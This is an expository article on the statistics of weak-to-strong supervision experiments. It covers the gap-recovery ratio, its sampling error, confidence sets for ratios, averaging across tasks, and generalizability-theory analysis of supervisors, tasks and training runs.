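# Measuring how much capability weak supervision recovers: gap-recovery ratios, generalizability theory and rater reliability

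## How oversight experiments measure recovered capability

In weak-to-strong experiments, a less capable AI model supplies the training labels for a more capable one. Researchers use these experiments to study how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check, a problem that is only beginning to arise in practice. They usually report the result as a single ratio, the performance gap recovered (PGR), which expresses how much of the stronger model's ability training recovers despite the poor labels.

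Developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind of answer more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes an assistant that produces a million lines of complicated code, too much for raters to judge reliably whether it follows the user's intentions and is safe to run. Some of their judgements will be wrong, and a model trained on them might learn the mistakes along with the task.

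Nobody can directly measure how well humans supervise a superhuman system on tasks that no human can mark, because those tasks have no answer key. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman system. The tasks have known answers, so the experimenters can mark the work of both models. The set-up needs no human participants and works with any pair of models, so other groups can repeat it quickly.

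A student model trained on bad labels might do better than the supervisor that wrote them, the argument goes, because it already acquired most of the relevant ability in pretraining, when it learned to predict huge amounts of text. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether code does what the user wanted. Training then only has to bring out that ability, which researchers call "eliciting" it, and even flawed labels might be good enough for that. But the student might instead simply learn to predict what its supervisor would have answered, including the errors. The experiments measure how much each of these happens.

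The small model is an imperfect substitute for a human, and Burns and colleagues name two differences that could make their results look too good. Future models may find it easy to imitate human errors because they will have trained on vast amounts of human writing, whereas today's large models have had no comparable training in imitating small models. Pretraining text also already includes examples of people doing most of the test tasks competently, but it would not include examples of a superhuman skill. To begin addressing the second difference, the team used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise newer vision models that had never seen a classification label in pretraining. The newer models still did much better than AlexNet.

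### Three training runs and a ratio

The design has three arms. For example, experimenters turn SciQ, a set of school science questions, into a yes-or-no task of judging whether a proposed answer is correct. They split the training questions in half and keep a separate test set.

In the first arm, researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model (train it a little further for this one task) on the first half of the questions, with correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor, and its score on the test set is the weak performance. The supervisor then labels the second half. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues kept these labels as probabilities, so the supervisor might give a proposed answer a 0.8 chance of being right instead of just labeling it "yes".

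In the second arm, the experimenters produce the strong student by fine-tuning a large pretrained model on the second half of the questions, using only the supervisor's labels. These labels are correct only where the supervisor was right. The student's test score, measured against the true answers, is the weak-to-strong performance.

For the third arm, Burns and colleagues fine-tune the same large pretrained model on correct labels. They intend its test score, the strong ceiling, to measure everything the strong model knows about the task, which makes it the student's target. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* describes the goal as eliciting the strong model's capabilities "as if we could train it on ground truth supervision". With a real superhuman system there would be no correct labels and so no third arm. PGR is therefore a laboratory measurement, useful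 for choosing methods before anyone has to rely on them.

The ratio puts the student's score on a scale that runs from the supervisor to the ceiling:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student score} - \text{supervisor score}}{\text{ceiling score} - \text{supervisor score}}$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60 per cent of the test questions right, the student 70 and the ceiling model 80. The student has covered 10 points of the 20-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 10/20 = 0.5. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) had GPT-2 supervise Qwen-14B on SciQ. The supervisor scored 64.7 per cent, the student 77.9 and the ceiling model 93.4, which gives a PGR of 13.2/28.7, or 0.46.

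A PGR of 0 means the student matched its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it matched the ceiling. The ratio is negative if the student scores below its supervisor. The ratio can also exceed 1, because the ceiling is the score of another trained model, and a different training method may produce a higher score.

The PGR depends on the supervisor's score and the ceiling as well as the student's score. In the invented example, if the supervisor scored 65 per cent instead of 60, the PGR would fall from 0.5 to 0.33, even though the student still scored 70. It would also fall to 0.33 if the supervisor stayed at 60 and the ceiling rose from 80 to 90. Each score is an estimate from a finite test, so sampling error in any of the three affects the ratio.

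### The results that established the metric

Burns and colleagues tried the design in three settings, with a family of GPT-4-type models whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The first was a collection of 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, all converted to yes-or-no questions and balanced so that guessing scores 50 per cent. The second was chess puzzles, where the model must produce the best next move. The third, using OpenAI's ChatGPT data, was reward modelling, the step in building a chatbot where a model learns to predict which of two replies a human labeller preferred.

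Students outperform their supervisors in almost every setting. This is surprising because plain fine-tuning rewards the student for reproducing the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data the student should reproduce them perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. EleutherAI, an AI research group, concludes that the effect depends on the student not being too good at fitting the labels. How closely the student copies a mistake depends on the kind of mistake. Theorists are still proposing explanations for why students improve on their supervisors at all, including the one in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026).

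Recovery varied widely between settings. On the language tasks, GPT-4 with plain fine-tuning on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. On chess, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and rose above 40 per cent only when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students had lower PGRs on chess, the reverse of the pattern on language tasks. Reward modelling had the weakest results, with a PGR of roughly 10 per cent that almost never exceeded 20 per cent, even when supervisor and student were close in size. This is a concern because reward modelling is the setting closest to how developers train assistants.

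The best-known number in the paper is higher than any of these. Burns and colleagues added what they call an auxiliary confidence loss to the training objective. A loss is the quantity that training pushes down, and theirs is a weighted sum of two parts:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat{f})$$

Here $f$ is the student's predicted probability, $f_w$ is the supervisor's label, and $\hat{f}$ is the student's prediction rounded to yes or no. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for disagreement between two sets of probabilities. The first term pushes the student's prediction towards the supervisor's label, and the second pushes it towards the student's own rounded prediction, even where that differs from the label. The weight $\alpha$ rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so that the student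 learns something about the task before its own predictions carry much weight.

With the confidence loss, the median PGR on language tasks reached nearly 80 per cent when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student, a pairing for which plain fine-tuning had recovered only about 25 per cent. People often compare the 80 per cent with the "about half" for plain training, which understates the improvement for this pairing. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training. It also does not transfer to every setting. When Lang and colleagues used it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, with GPT-2 as supervisor, the student scored 62.2 per cent against the supervisor's 64.9, a PGR of about minus 11 per cent.

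Researchers were still using the metric in 2026. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains PGR to a general audience on the same 0-to-1 scale, with the weak model again standing in for humans. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of that project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a team of AI agents whose task was to raise PGR, and they raised it to 0.97. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines PGR with prediction error instead of accuracy, which reverses the subtractions but doesn't change the meaning.

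Some recent papers report a figure that resembles PGR but has a different zero point. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) measures "recovery" from the strong model's score before any training, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor's score. In one of the paper's comparisons, averaged over five question-answering benchmarks, the weak teacher scores 43.1 per cent. The strong model scores 73.8 per cent untrained, 74.7 after plain training on the teacher's labels and 81.2 after training on correct labels. The paper's formula gives a recovery of 12 per cent, while the same student's PGR is 83 per cent. The untrained model would already have a PGR of 81 per cent, so a student can have a high PGR even if it learned almost nothing from its supervisor.

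### Experiments with a judge and no student

A second family of oversight experiments trains no student. Instead, it measures how accurately a weak judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides whether an answer is right with help from one or more experts who are better able to tell. In a debate, two experts argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one, in some versions after questioning them between rounds. In a consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, and in the standard version the experimenters assign the wrong answer half the time.

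*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an early version of this experiment. Human judges answered questions about a story they had not read, while the debaters had the full text and could reveal short quotations. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also hid the story from the judges, but used language models as the experts and both people and models as judges. It also measured a floor and a ceiling for the model judges. The floor was a naive judge that saw only the question and the two answers, and the ceiling was an expert judge that had the whole text.

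Applying the same division to the floor, result and ceiling here would give a ratio that looks like a PGR but measures something else. In Khan and colleagues' design, the judge lacks a document, so the ratio would measure how much of the document's value reached the judge through others' arguments, not what a strong model does after training on the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the design to mathematics, coding and logic in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and they say their results are not direct evidence about debate as a training method.

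The two families overlap at one point, because a judge's verdict can serve as a training label. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) have a strong model propose a solution, a critic agree or disagree with it, and a weaker judge mark the solution correct or incorrect. They evaluate how good those marks would be as rewards but do not train a model on them. In terms of the three-arm design, they examine the supervisor's labels but not the student. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) adds a measurement of the judge's belief before the debate, because the debate would otherwise look effective when the judge already knew the answer.

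Terminology can obscure this difference. Many authors reserve "scalable oversight" for methods that strengthen the overseer, such as debate, and treat weak-to-strong training as a separate approach that improves how the student learns from imperfect labels. *Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization* calls the two orthogonal. *Is weak-to-strong generalization an alignment technique?* objects that weak-to-strong training also counts as scalable oversight if the term is defined broadly, as any method for humans to supervise superhuman models. For measurement, the important distinction is whether the experiment trained a student, because the score then depends on the student's training as well as the supervisor.

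Lang and colleagues' figures show how PGR can depend on both the task and the supervisor. Under plain fine-tuning, with GPT-2 supervising Qwen-14B, PGR was 46 per cent on SciQ, 21 per cent on CosmosQA (a set of questions about everyday situations) and 4 per cent on BoolQ. With a better supervisor, Qwen-1.8B, the first two figures hardly moved, at 45 and 21 per cent, while BoolQ rose to 18. It is hard to attribute the 46 per cent to the student or the supervisor alone, since PGR varied widely across datasets with the same pair of models, and replacing the supervisor made a large difference on only one dataset. A second training run from a different random starting point could also have shifted any of these figures by an amount that can't be estimated from a single run. A single reported PGR therefore doesn't show how much of the result is due to the supervisor, the task, the student or chance.

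## What sampling error and averaging do to the gap-recovery ratio

The three scores in a PGR, for the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model, each depend partly on which questions were in the test. Another 500 questions of the same kind would have changed each score, usually by only a point or two, even without any retraining. But PGR divides by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, so if that gap is also only a few points, these small differences can change the ratio greatly.

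### How errors in three scores combine

W, S and C are the supervisor's, student's and ceiling scores, and P is the PGR. If a model's true accuracy is p, its score on n randomly chosen questions has a variance of p(1−p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this variance, and the score falls within two standard errors of p about 95 per cent of the time. For example, if a model is right 70 per cent of the time, its score on a 500-question test has a variance of 0.00042 and a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

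A small error e affects P differently depending on which score it is in. If the student's score is too high by e, P rises by e/(C−W). If the ceiling is too high by e, P falls by about Pe/(C−W). If the supervisor's score is too high by e, P falls by about (1−P)e/(C−W), because the numerator and the denominator both shrink. When the three errors are independent, their squared effects add up:

$$\text{Var}(P) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(S) + (1-P)^2\,\text{Var}(W) + P^2\,\text{Var}(C)}{(C-W)^2}$$

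Sampling error in the student's score always has full weight in the ratio's error. As the student recovers more of the gap, the supervisor's error matters less and the ceiling's matters more. Halving the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling doubles the ratio's standard error.

The earlier invented example, with W = 0.60, S = 0.70 and C = 0.80, had a PGR of 0.5. On a 500-question test, its standard error is √(0.00042 + 0.25 × 0.00048 + 0.25 × 0.00032) / 0.20, or about 0.12. If the scores were instead 0.70, 0.725 and 0.75, the PGR would still be 0.5, but its standard error would be about 0.49. The range within two standard errors would then run from a student much worse than its supervisor to one well above the ceiling. Measuring this PGR as precisely as the first would take about 7,700 questions.

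Some published experiments have gaps small enough for sampling error to distort the PGR. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, trained students on mathematics problems, keeping only the answers their supervisor gave consistently. They scored 13 versions of a DeepSeek student on a 500-question subset of the MATH benchmark and again on about 5,000 questions. One version had a PGR of 100 per cent on the small test and 76 per cent on the large one. The gap on the small test was 8.2 points, so one question changed the PGR by 2.4 points. If errors are independent, the formula gives this student's PGR a standard error of about 31 points on the small test and 6 on the large one, so chance could easily account for the whole drop. Seven of the 13 versions scored above the ceiling on the small test, but only three did on the large one.

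Shi and colleagues conclude that 500 questions are enough, and the accuracies on the two tests are similar. They attribute the lower PGRs to the supervisor's lower score on the large test. That can't explain the drop in PGR from 100 to 76 per cent, because a student that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 100 per cent whatever the supervisor scores. Most of the drop came from the student's score, which fell from 19.6 to 17.6 per cent.

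Retraining the student adds more variation. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained every student three times with different random seeds. One task was slot filling, in which a model picks out details such as a restaurant's name from a request. With OPT-1.3B as supervisor, the student scored 0.660 on a 0-to-1 scale, with a standard deviation of 0.059 between runs. Because the gap was only 0.083, the PGR of −0.066 had a standard deviation of 0.715. On science questions with the same supervisor, the gap was 0.199 and the student's score had a standard deviation of 0.005. The PGR there was 0.541, with a standard deviation of 0.026.

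In both cases the spread in PGR is almost exactly the student's spread divided by the gap, a calculation that ignores error in the supervisor and ceiling scores. In *Ratios*, a guide to confidence limits for experimental psychologists, Franz (2007) calls a similar shortcut the "zero-variance" method and warns that it often understates the uncertainty. In the invented example with the 20-point gap, the shortcut would give a standard error of 0.10 instead of 0.12. For a student that reaches the ceiling, it leaves out about half the variance. A standard deviation from three runs is also rough, and separating variation between runs from variation between questions and between supervisors requires estimating the variance components.

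### When the models answer the same questions

Experimenters normally give all three models the same test, so the errors are not independent. If the test happens to be hard, all three scores fall together and much of the error cancels. To take account of this, score each model's answer to each question as 1 or 0 (written s, w and c) and compute

$$d = s - (1-P)\,w - P\,c$$

for every question. The standard error of the PGR is the standard deviation of d, divided by √n and by the gap. A question that all three models get right, or all three get wrong, has a d of zero. If the correlation between each pair of models' answers is 0.5, the variance roughly halves, and the standard errors in the two invented examples fall from 0.12 to 0.09 and from 0.49 to 0.35.

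Some positive correlation is likely. Burns and colleagues found that plainly trained students often agreed with their supervisor on noticeably more test questions than the supervisor answered correctly, which would not happen if their answers were unrelated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that anyone comparing models publish the question-level differences, their standard errors and the correlations between models' scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that matching two models' answers problem by problem on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, gives a standard error of about 4 points. Also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to 1 or 2 points.

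Related test items have the opposite effect. Burns and colleagues split each multiple-choice question into several yes-or-no items, one per candidate answer. A model that misunderstands the question may get all of them wrong, so 500 items from 250 questions provide less information than 500 separate questions. The remedy is to sum d within each question, then compute the standard deviation across questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that standard errors that account for repeated answers to the same item can be more than three times the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small.

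### Gaps too small to divide by

The variance formula is an approximation that treats the ratio as linear near the estimate. This works when the gap is many standard errors wide. When the gap could plausibly be zero, the true ratio could be a very large positive or negative number, and a symmetrical margin around 0.5 can't express that. If the estimated gap follows a normal distribution, the estimated ratio has no mean or variance.

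Fieller's method, a classic solution to this problem, avoids the division. If the true PGR is r, then S − W should equal r(C − W) apart from sampling error. The 95 per cent confidence set contains every r for which the two sides differ by no more than 1.96 times the standard error of their difference. The table compares Fieller's method with the simple approximation for the invented examples, each with 500 questions.

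| W, S, C | Questions | Standard error | Simple 95% interval | Fieller 95% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | Different for each model | 0.12 | 0.26 to 0.74 | 0.24 to 0.75 |
| 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | Same, correlation 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.32 to 0.67 |
| 0.70, 0.725, 0.75 | Different for each model | 0.49 | −0.46 to 1.46 | Every number |
| 0.70, 0.725, 0.75 | Same, correlation 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.18 to 1.18 | −0.63 to 1.54 |

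With a 20-point gap, the two methods agree. With a 5-point gap and separate questions, the Fieller set excludes no ratio, because the gap is only 1.8 standard errors from zero. Von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, explain that this result is correct because any ratio is possible when neither the numerator nor the denominator is clearly different from zero. They also cite proofs that a method that always gives finite intervals can miss its stated confidence level by any amount.

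That result also applies to the ordinary bootstrap, in which the analyst resamples the test questions many times, recomputes the ratio each time and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results. In Franz's simulations, the ordinary bootstrap and the simple approximation were reliable only when the denominator was more than about three standard errors from zero. With 500 separate questions and accuracies around 70 per cent, that means a gap of at least 8 or 9 points. Hwang's variant of the bootstrap resamples the test statistic in Fieller's method instead of the ratio. It remains reliable with small gaps and works better with skewed data, but it needs more than about 15 observations.

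The gap between supervisor and ceiling can also be negative. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) had Mistral-7B supervise Llama3-8B on a set of everyday ethical judgements. The supervisor scored 89.4 per cent, the ceiling model 86.5 and the plainly trained student 66.9. The student's PGR would have been 7.8, because both the numerator and the denominator are negative. Guo and Yang declare PGR invalid in such cases and print a dash. On a set of school mathematics problems, the ceiling model scored one point above the supervisor with the same pair of models. The student scored 2.4 points below the supervisor, and the table gives a PGR of −2.43. This PGR is valid by their rule but has nearly the same problem, since a slightly different test could have flipped its sign.

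### Averaging over tasks

Most papers report one PGR for many tasks, and how they combine the tasks can matter more than any of the errors above. Suppose the weak supervisor, student and ceiling score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 on task A, and 0.70, 0.72 and 0.71 on task B. The PGRs are 0.5 and 2.0, and their mean of 1.25 suggests that students typically beat the ceiling. Averaging the scores first gives a mean recovered amount of 0.06 and a mean gap of 0.105, for a PGR of 0.57.

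The ratio of the means is an average of the separate PGRs weighted by each task's gap, as *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) shows for a wider class of scores. Task A gets 20 times the weight of task B because its gap is 20 times as large. The mean of the ratios gives the recovery on a typical task, counting every task equally, while the ratio of the means gives the share of all the available points that the students recovered. A one-point gap on a 500-question test contains hardly any information about recovery, yet it can dominate the mean of the ratios. Weighting by gap reduces its influence, though someone who cares about a task with a small gap may object to giving it so little weight.

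Franz's simulations also showed problems with the plain mean. When every observation had the same true ratio plus noise, the mean of the individual ratios was much more variable than the ratio of the means, and it was too high or too low depending on how noisy the denominator was. Larger samples made its confidence intervals less accurate, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. Real tasks differ in their true PGR, so the simulations don't apply exactly, but noise in small gaps will distort a mean of PGRs in the same way. The ratio of the means also has some bias, which shrinks as the test grows.

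Burns and colleagues used the median over their 22 language tasks because one extreme value can't move it far. This only helps when there are enough tasks. With only tasks A and B, the median is 1.25, the same as the mean. Adding a third task with scores of 0.55, 0.61 and 0.75, which give a PGR of 0.3, lowers the median to 0.5, while the mean is still 0.93. The ratio of the means is 0.44. Franz found that discarding the most extreme ratios before averaging made the estimate steadier but didn't remove the bias. The median discards everything except the middle, so it is probably also biased when many of the gaps are small.

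Another option is to drop any task whose gap is below some threshold, say 5 points. This removes the absurd values but also changes which tasks the result describes. Only tasks on which the supervisor is far behind remain, and Burns and colleagues' chess results show that recovery can depend heavily on how far behind it is. Guo and Yang's dashes, which mark results without a valid PGR, illustrate the danger of leaving results out. An average over the valid PGRs would omit the student that scored 66.9 per cent on ethical judgements, which had fallen further below its supervisor than any other in their main comparison.

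Keeping only the tasks whose measured gap passes a threshold also biases the PGR in a less obvious way. Among tasks with a true gap near the threshold, the ones that pass are mostly those where chance made the supervisor's score too low or the ceiling too high. Suppose the true scores are 0.70 for the supervisor, 0.74 for the student and 0.75 for the ceiling, which gives a PGR of 0.8. If the supervisor's measured score is 0.69 and the measured ceiling is 0.76, the PGR falls to 0.71. Errors of equal size in these directions always pull the PGR towards 0.5. Experimenters can avoid this bias by measuring the gaps on separate questions and choosing the tasks before they train any students. They should also list the tasks they dropped, with all three scores. Reporting only the ratios with finite confidence intervals is no solution either, since Franz notes that the real confidence level of those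 intervals can then be arbitrarily low.

Averaging PGRs over supervisors is safer when the supervisors' scores are similar. Cui and colleagues trained one student on labels from five supervisors, computed a PGR against each supervisor and took the mean. In slot filling, their best method before a final round of preference training had a student score of 0.721. That works out to a PGR of 0.60 against the best supervisor and 0.72 against the worst, and the mean of the ratios is close to the ratio of the means. The PGRs differ only because each uses a different supervisor's score as its zero point.

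### What to print beside the ratio

PGR is still worth reporting because it shows how large a gain is relative to the gap. A 5-point gain closes most of a 6-point gap but only an eighth of a 40-point gap. PGR also puts tasks with different scoring systems on one scale. Converting accuracy to a percentage, or correcting it for guessing, leaves PGR unchanged because any added constant or multiplier cancels. Other conversions do change it. For example, scores of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99 give a PGR of 0.77, but only 0.43 after a conversion to log-odds. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same kind of scale to combine benchmarks. It places each score relative to those of a lower and an upper reference model, and keeps values outside the range from 0 to 1. The model's developers replaced the upper reference with stronger models as work went on, so the same raw score could get a lower value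 later, just as PGR falls when the ceiling rises.

Readers can check a PGR if the paper also reports W, S and C, with the number of questions and training runs behind each. The paper should give a standard error for the gap and a Fieller or Hwang interval for the ratio, computed from question-level answers. If it covers several tasks, it should give the result for each as well as the ratio of the means. If the gap is within three standard errors of zero, the differences S − W and C − W are more informative than their ratio. Health economists face the same problem when they divide a treatment's extra cost by its extra benefit, and *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events* advises showing the joint distribution of the two differences instead of relying on an interval for the ratio alone. Rankings avoid the division, but they discard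 the distances between models, as *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) points out.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, report an outperforming ratio alongside PGR. It needs a fourth model, made by training the strong model directly on the small set of correct labels that the experimenters used for the supervisor. The ratio is that model's prediction error divided by the student's. Weak supervision is worthwhile only if the ratio is above 1, because below 1 the strong model does better when trained directly on the correct labels. The denominator is the student's error instead of a difference between two models, so it is rarely close to zero. If we use error rates in place of Dong and colleagues' measure, a student that scores 70 per cent on 500 questions has an error almost 15 standard errors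 above zero.

The two ratios can disagree. In one of Dong and colleagues' simulations, the supervisor and student relied on largely the same features of the data. The student outperformed its supervisor, so its PGR was positive, but it did worse than the strong model trained directly on the supervisor's few correct labels.

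## Generalizability theory applied to an oversight experiment

A standard error based on test questions accounts only for the choice of questions. The result of an oversight experiment could also have been different with another supervisor, task or random seed. Psychologists had a similar problem with tests marked by people, and Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and Nageswari Rajaratnam developed generalizability theory in the 1960s to address it.

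Classical test theory, the older approach, treats an observed score as a true score plus a single error term, X = T + E, where E includes everything that could change the score from one occasion to the next. Generalizability theory splits E by source and estimates the size of each part. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, describe a study in which two interviewers each talked to 20 disaster survivors and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. Real differences between survivors had a variance of 1.84. The variance from survivors' relative scores changing between interviewers was almost as large (1.82), but the variance from their changing between raters was only 0.27. Another 1.58 was unexplained.

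If the researchers had only checked whether two raters of the same interview agreed, these figures would have given a reliability of about 0.66. The reliability was 0.33 when both the interviewer and the rater changed. Experimenters who retrain a student several times on one supervisor's labels can overestimate reliability in the same way. The runs may agree closely, but another supervisor's labels might have given a different result.

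### Objects, facets and designs

The object of measurement is whatever the experiment is meant to tell apart, such as students, training methods or oversight protocols. A facet is a condition that could have been different, such as the supervisor, task or training run. If the object is the student, its "universe score", which replaces the true score, is its average score over all the supervisors, tasks and runs the experimenter would have accepted.

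The experimenter has to decide which supervisors count as acceptable. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, imagines a researcher designing a writing test whose raters are college instructors with doctorates in English. The results might be of little use to someone who wants high-school teachers as raters. In an oversight experiment, the acceptable supervisors might be all language models of about GPT-2's size, retrained copies of one small model, or human annotators. Retrained copies will probably differ from one another less than separate models do, and data on small models cannot show how much human annotators differ.

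Two facets are crossed if every condition of one occurs with every condition of the other, for example if every supervisor labels every task. Supervisors are nested within students if each student has its own supervisors. Training runs are normally nested within students, since one student's first run has no special connection with another's. Readers who compare results from different papers often use a nested design without realising it, because each team trained its students with its own supervisors.

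A facet is random if its conditions stand for a larger set, and fixed if they are the only ones of interest. The choice can change the result a lot. In Brennan's example, each person writes on three topics and two raters mark every piece. If the topics stand for many possible topics, 74 per cent of the variance in comparisons between people reflects real differences. If only these three topics matter, the same data give 88 per cent, according to *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education. The higher figure applies only to those three topics. Similarly, tasks are fixed if a paper's claim is only about which student did best on its 22 datasets, and random if the claim is about which student is best at language tasks.

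### The variance model and its two coefficients

Suppose every student *o* learns from every supervisor *w* on every task *t*, with several training runs *r* for each combination. The score from one run is

$$X_{owtr} = \mu + \nu_o + \nu_w + \nu_t + \nu_{ow} + \nu_{ot} + \nu_{wt} + \nu_{owt} + e_{owtr}$$

Here μ is the overall mean. The three main effects are how much better than average the student is ($\nu_o$), how much the supervisor raises or lowers every student's score ($\nu_w$) and how easy the task is ($\nu_t$). The interactions are departures from what the main effects predict. A student may learn unusually well from one supervisor ($\nu_{ow}$) or be unusually good at one task ($\nu_{ot}$), and a supervisor may give unusually good labels on one task ($\nu_{wt}$). The three-way interaction $\nu_{owt}$ covers anything peculiar to one combination of student, supervisor and task, and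 $e$ is the chance difference between runs. These effects are uncorrelated by assumption, so the total variance is the sum of their variances, called the variance components, which a G-study estimates.

Now suppose the experimenter averages each student's scores over $n_w$ supervisors, $n_t$ tasks and $n_r$ runs per combination. An easy task or a good supervisor raises every student's score equally, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. The error in a comparison comes only from the interactions that involve the student, and from the runs. Its variance is the relative error variance:

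$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2(ow)}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma^2(ot)}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2(owt)}{n_w n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2(e)}{n_w n_t n_r}$$

If the score itself matters, the general effects of the supervisors and tasks are errors too, which gives the absolute error variance:

$$\sigma^2(\Delta) = \sigma^2(\delta) + \frac{\sigma^2(w)}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma^2(t)}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2(wt)}{n_w n_t}$$

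The generalizability coefficient uses relative error and the dependability coefficient uses absolute error:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2(o)}{\sigma^2(o) + \sigma^2(\delta)} \qquad\qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2(o)}{\sigma^2(o) + \sigma^2(\Delta)}$$

Both coefficients run from 0 to 1, and dependability is never higher than generalizability. Adding runs reduces only the last term of the relative error, so an experiment with one supervisor and a hundred runs still has all of $\sigma^2(ow)$ in its error. A D-study compares designs by putting their planned numbers of supervisors, tasks and runs into these formulas.

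### Three students and three supervisors

In this invented example, experimenters train each of three strong models once on labels from each of three supervisors. All nine runs use the same task, and each score is the percentage of correct answers.

| | Supervisor 1 | Supervisor 2 | Supervisor 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 60 | 64 | 68 | 64 |
| Student B | 70 | 72 | 80 | 74 |
| Student C | 74 | 83 | 86 | 81 |
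| Mean | 68 | 73 | 78 | 73 |

The calculation starts with mean squares, which measure how widely the scores spread. The students' means differ from the overall mean of 73 by −9, 1 and 8. The squares of these differences add up to 146. Multiplying by the three scores in each row and dividing by 2, the number of students minus one, gives a mean square of 219. The same steps give 75 for the supervisors.

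The rest of the variation is whatever the row and column means don't predict. Student C is 8 points above the overall mean and Supervisor 1 is 5 points below it, so the predicted score for that pair is 76. The actual score is 74, which leaves a residual of −2. The squares of the nine residuals add up to 16. Dividing by (3−1) × (3−1) gives a mean square of 4.

Residual variation alone would make the students' means differ a little, so the mean square of 219 overstates the real differences between students. Its expected value is the residual variance plus three times the student component, so the student component is (219 − 4)/3 = 71.7. The supervisor component is (75 − 4)/3 = 23.7, and the residual component, which combines interaction and error, is 4.

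With one supervisor, the generalizability coefficient is 71.7/(71.7 + 4) = 0.95. The dependability coefficient is 71.7/(71.7 + 23.7 + 4) = 0.72.

One supervisor is therefore enough to rank these students on this task. The difference between two students trained by the same supervisor has a standard error of √(2 × 4), or 2.8 points, while the students' means differ by at least 7 points. A single score is less reliable when quoted on its own, because its absolute standard error is √27.7, or 5.3 points. Student B's score, for example, ranges from 70 to 80 depending on the supervisor. Anyone who quotes one of these scores should also say which supervisor produced it.

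If the two students had different supervisors, the standard error of the difference would rise to 7.4 points. Student C scores higher than Student B with every supervisor, but B scores 80 with Supervisor 3 while C scores 74 with Supervisor 1. A reader who took one score from each of two papers could easily rank the students in the wrong order.

The same table can also be used to find the supervisor with the most useful labels. The supervisor then becomes the object of measurement and the student becomes a facet. With one student, the generalizability coefficient is 23.7/(23.7 + 4) = 0.86, and the dependability coefficient is only 0.24.

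The 0.95 is uncertain because it is based on only three students. A standard 95 per cent interval, calculated from the ratio of the mean squares 219 and 4, runs from 0.58 to 0.999. The coefficient also depends on how much the students differ. If the student component were 4 instead of 71.7, the coefficient would be 0.5, even with the same error in each score. The standard errors in percentage points are therefore worth reporting too.

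### What each design cannot separate

In *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, Brennan (2017) uses the phrase "the problem of one" for designs with only one condition of some facet. In these designs, the facet's effects merge with other effects, and researchers can't separate them without new data.

| The experiment has only one | What merges |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | The student component absorbs the student-by-supervisor interaction. The supervisor's own effect becomes part of the mean. |
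| Student | The supervisor component absorbs the interaction. There is no student component, so no coefficient for students. |
| Task | The student component absorbs the student-by-task interaction, and the supervisor component absorbs the supervisor-by-task interaction. |
| Run per combination | The three-way interaction merges with chance differences between runs. |
| Supervisor per student, different for each | Student effects, supervisor effects and their interaction all merge. |

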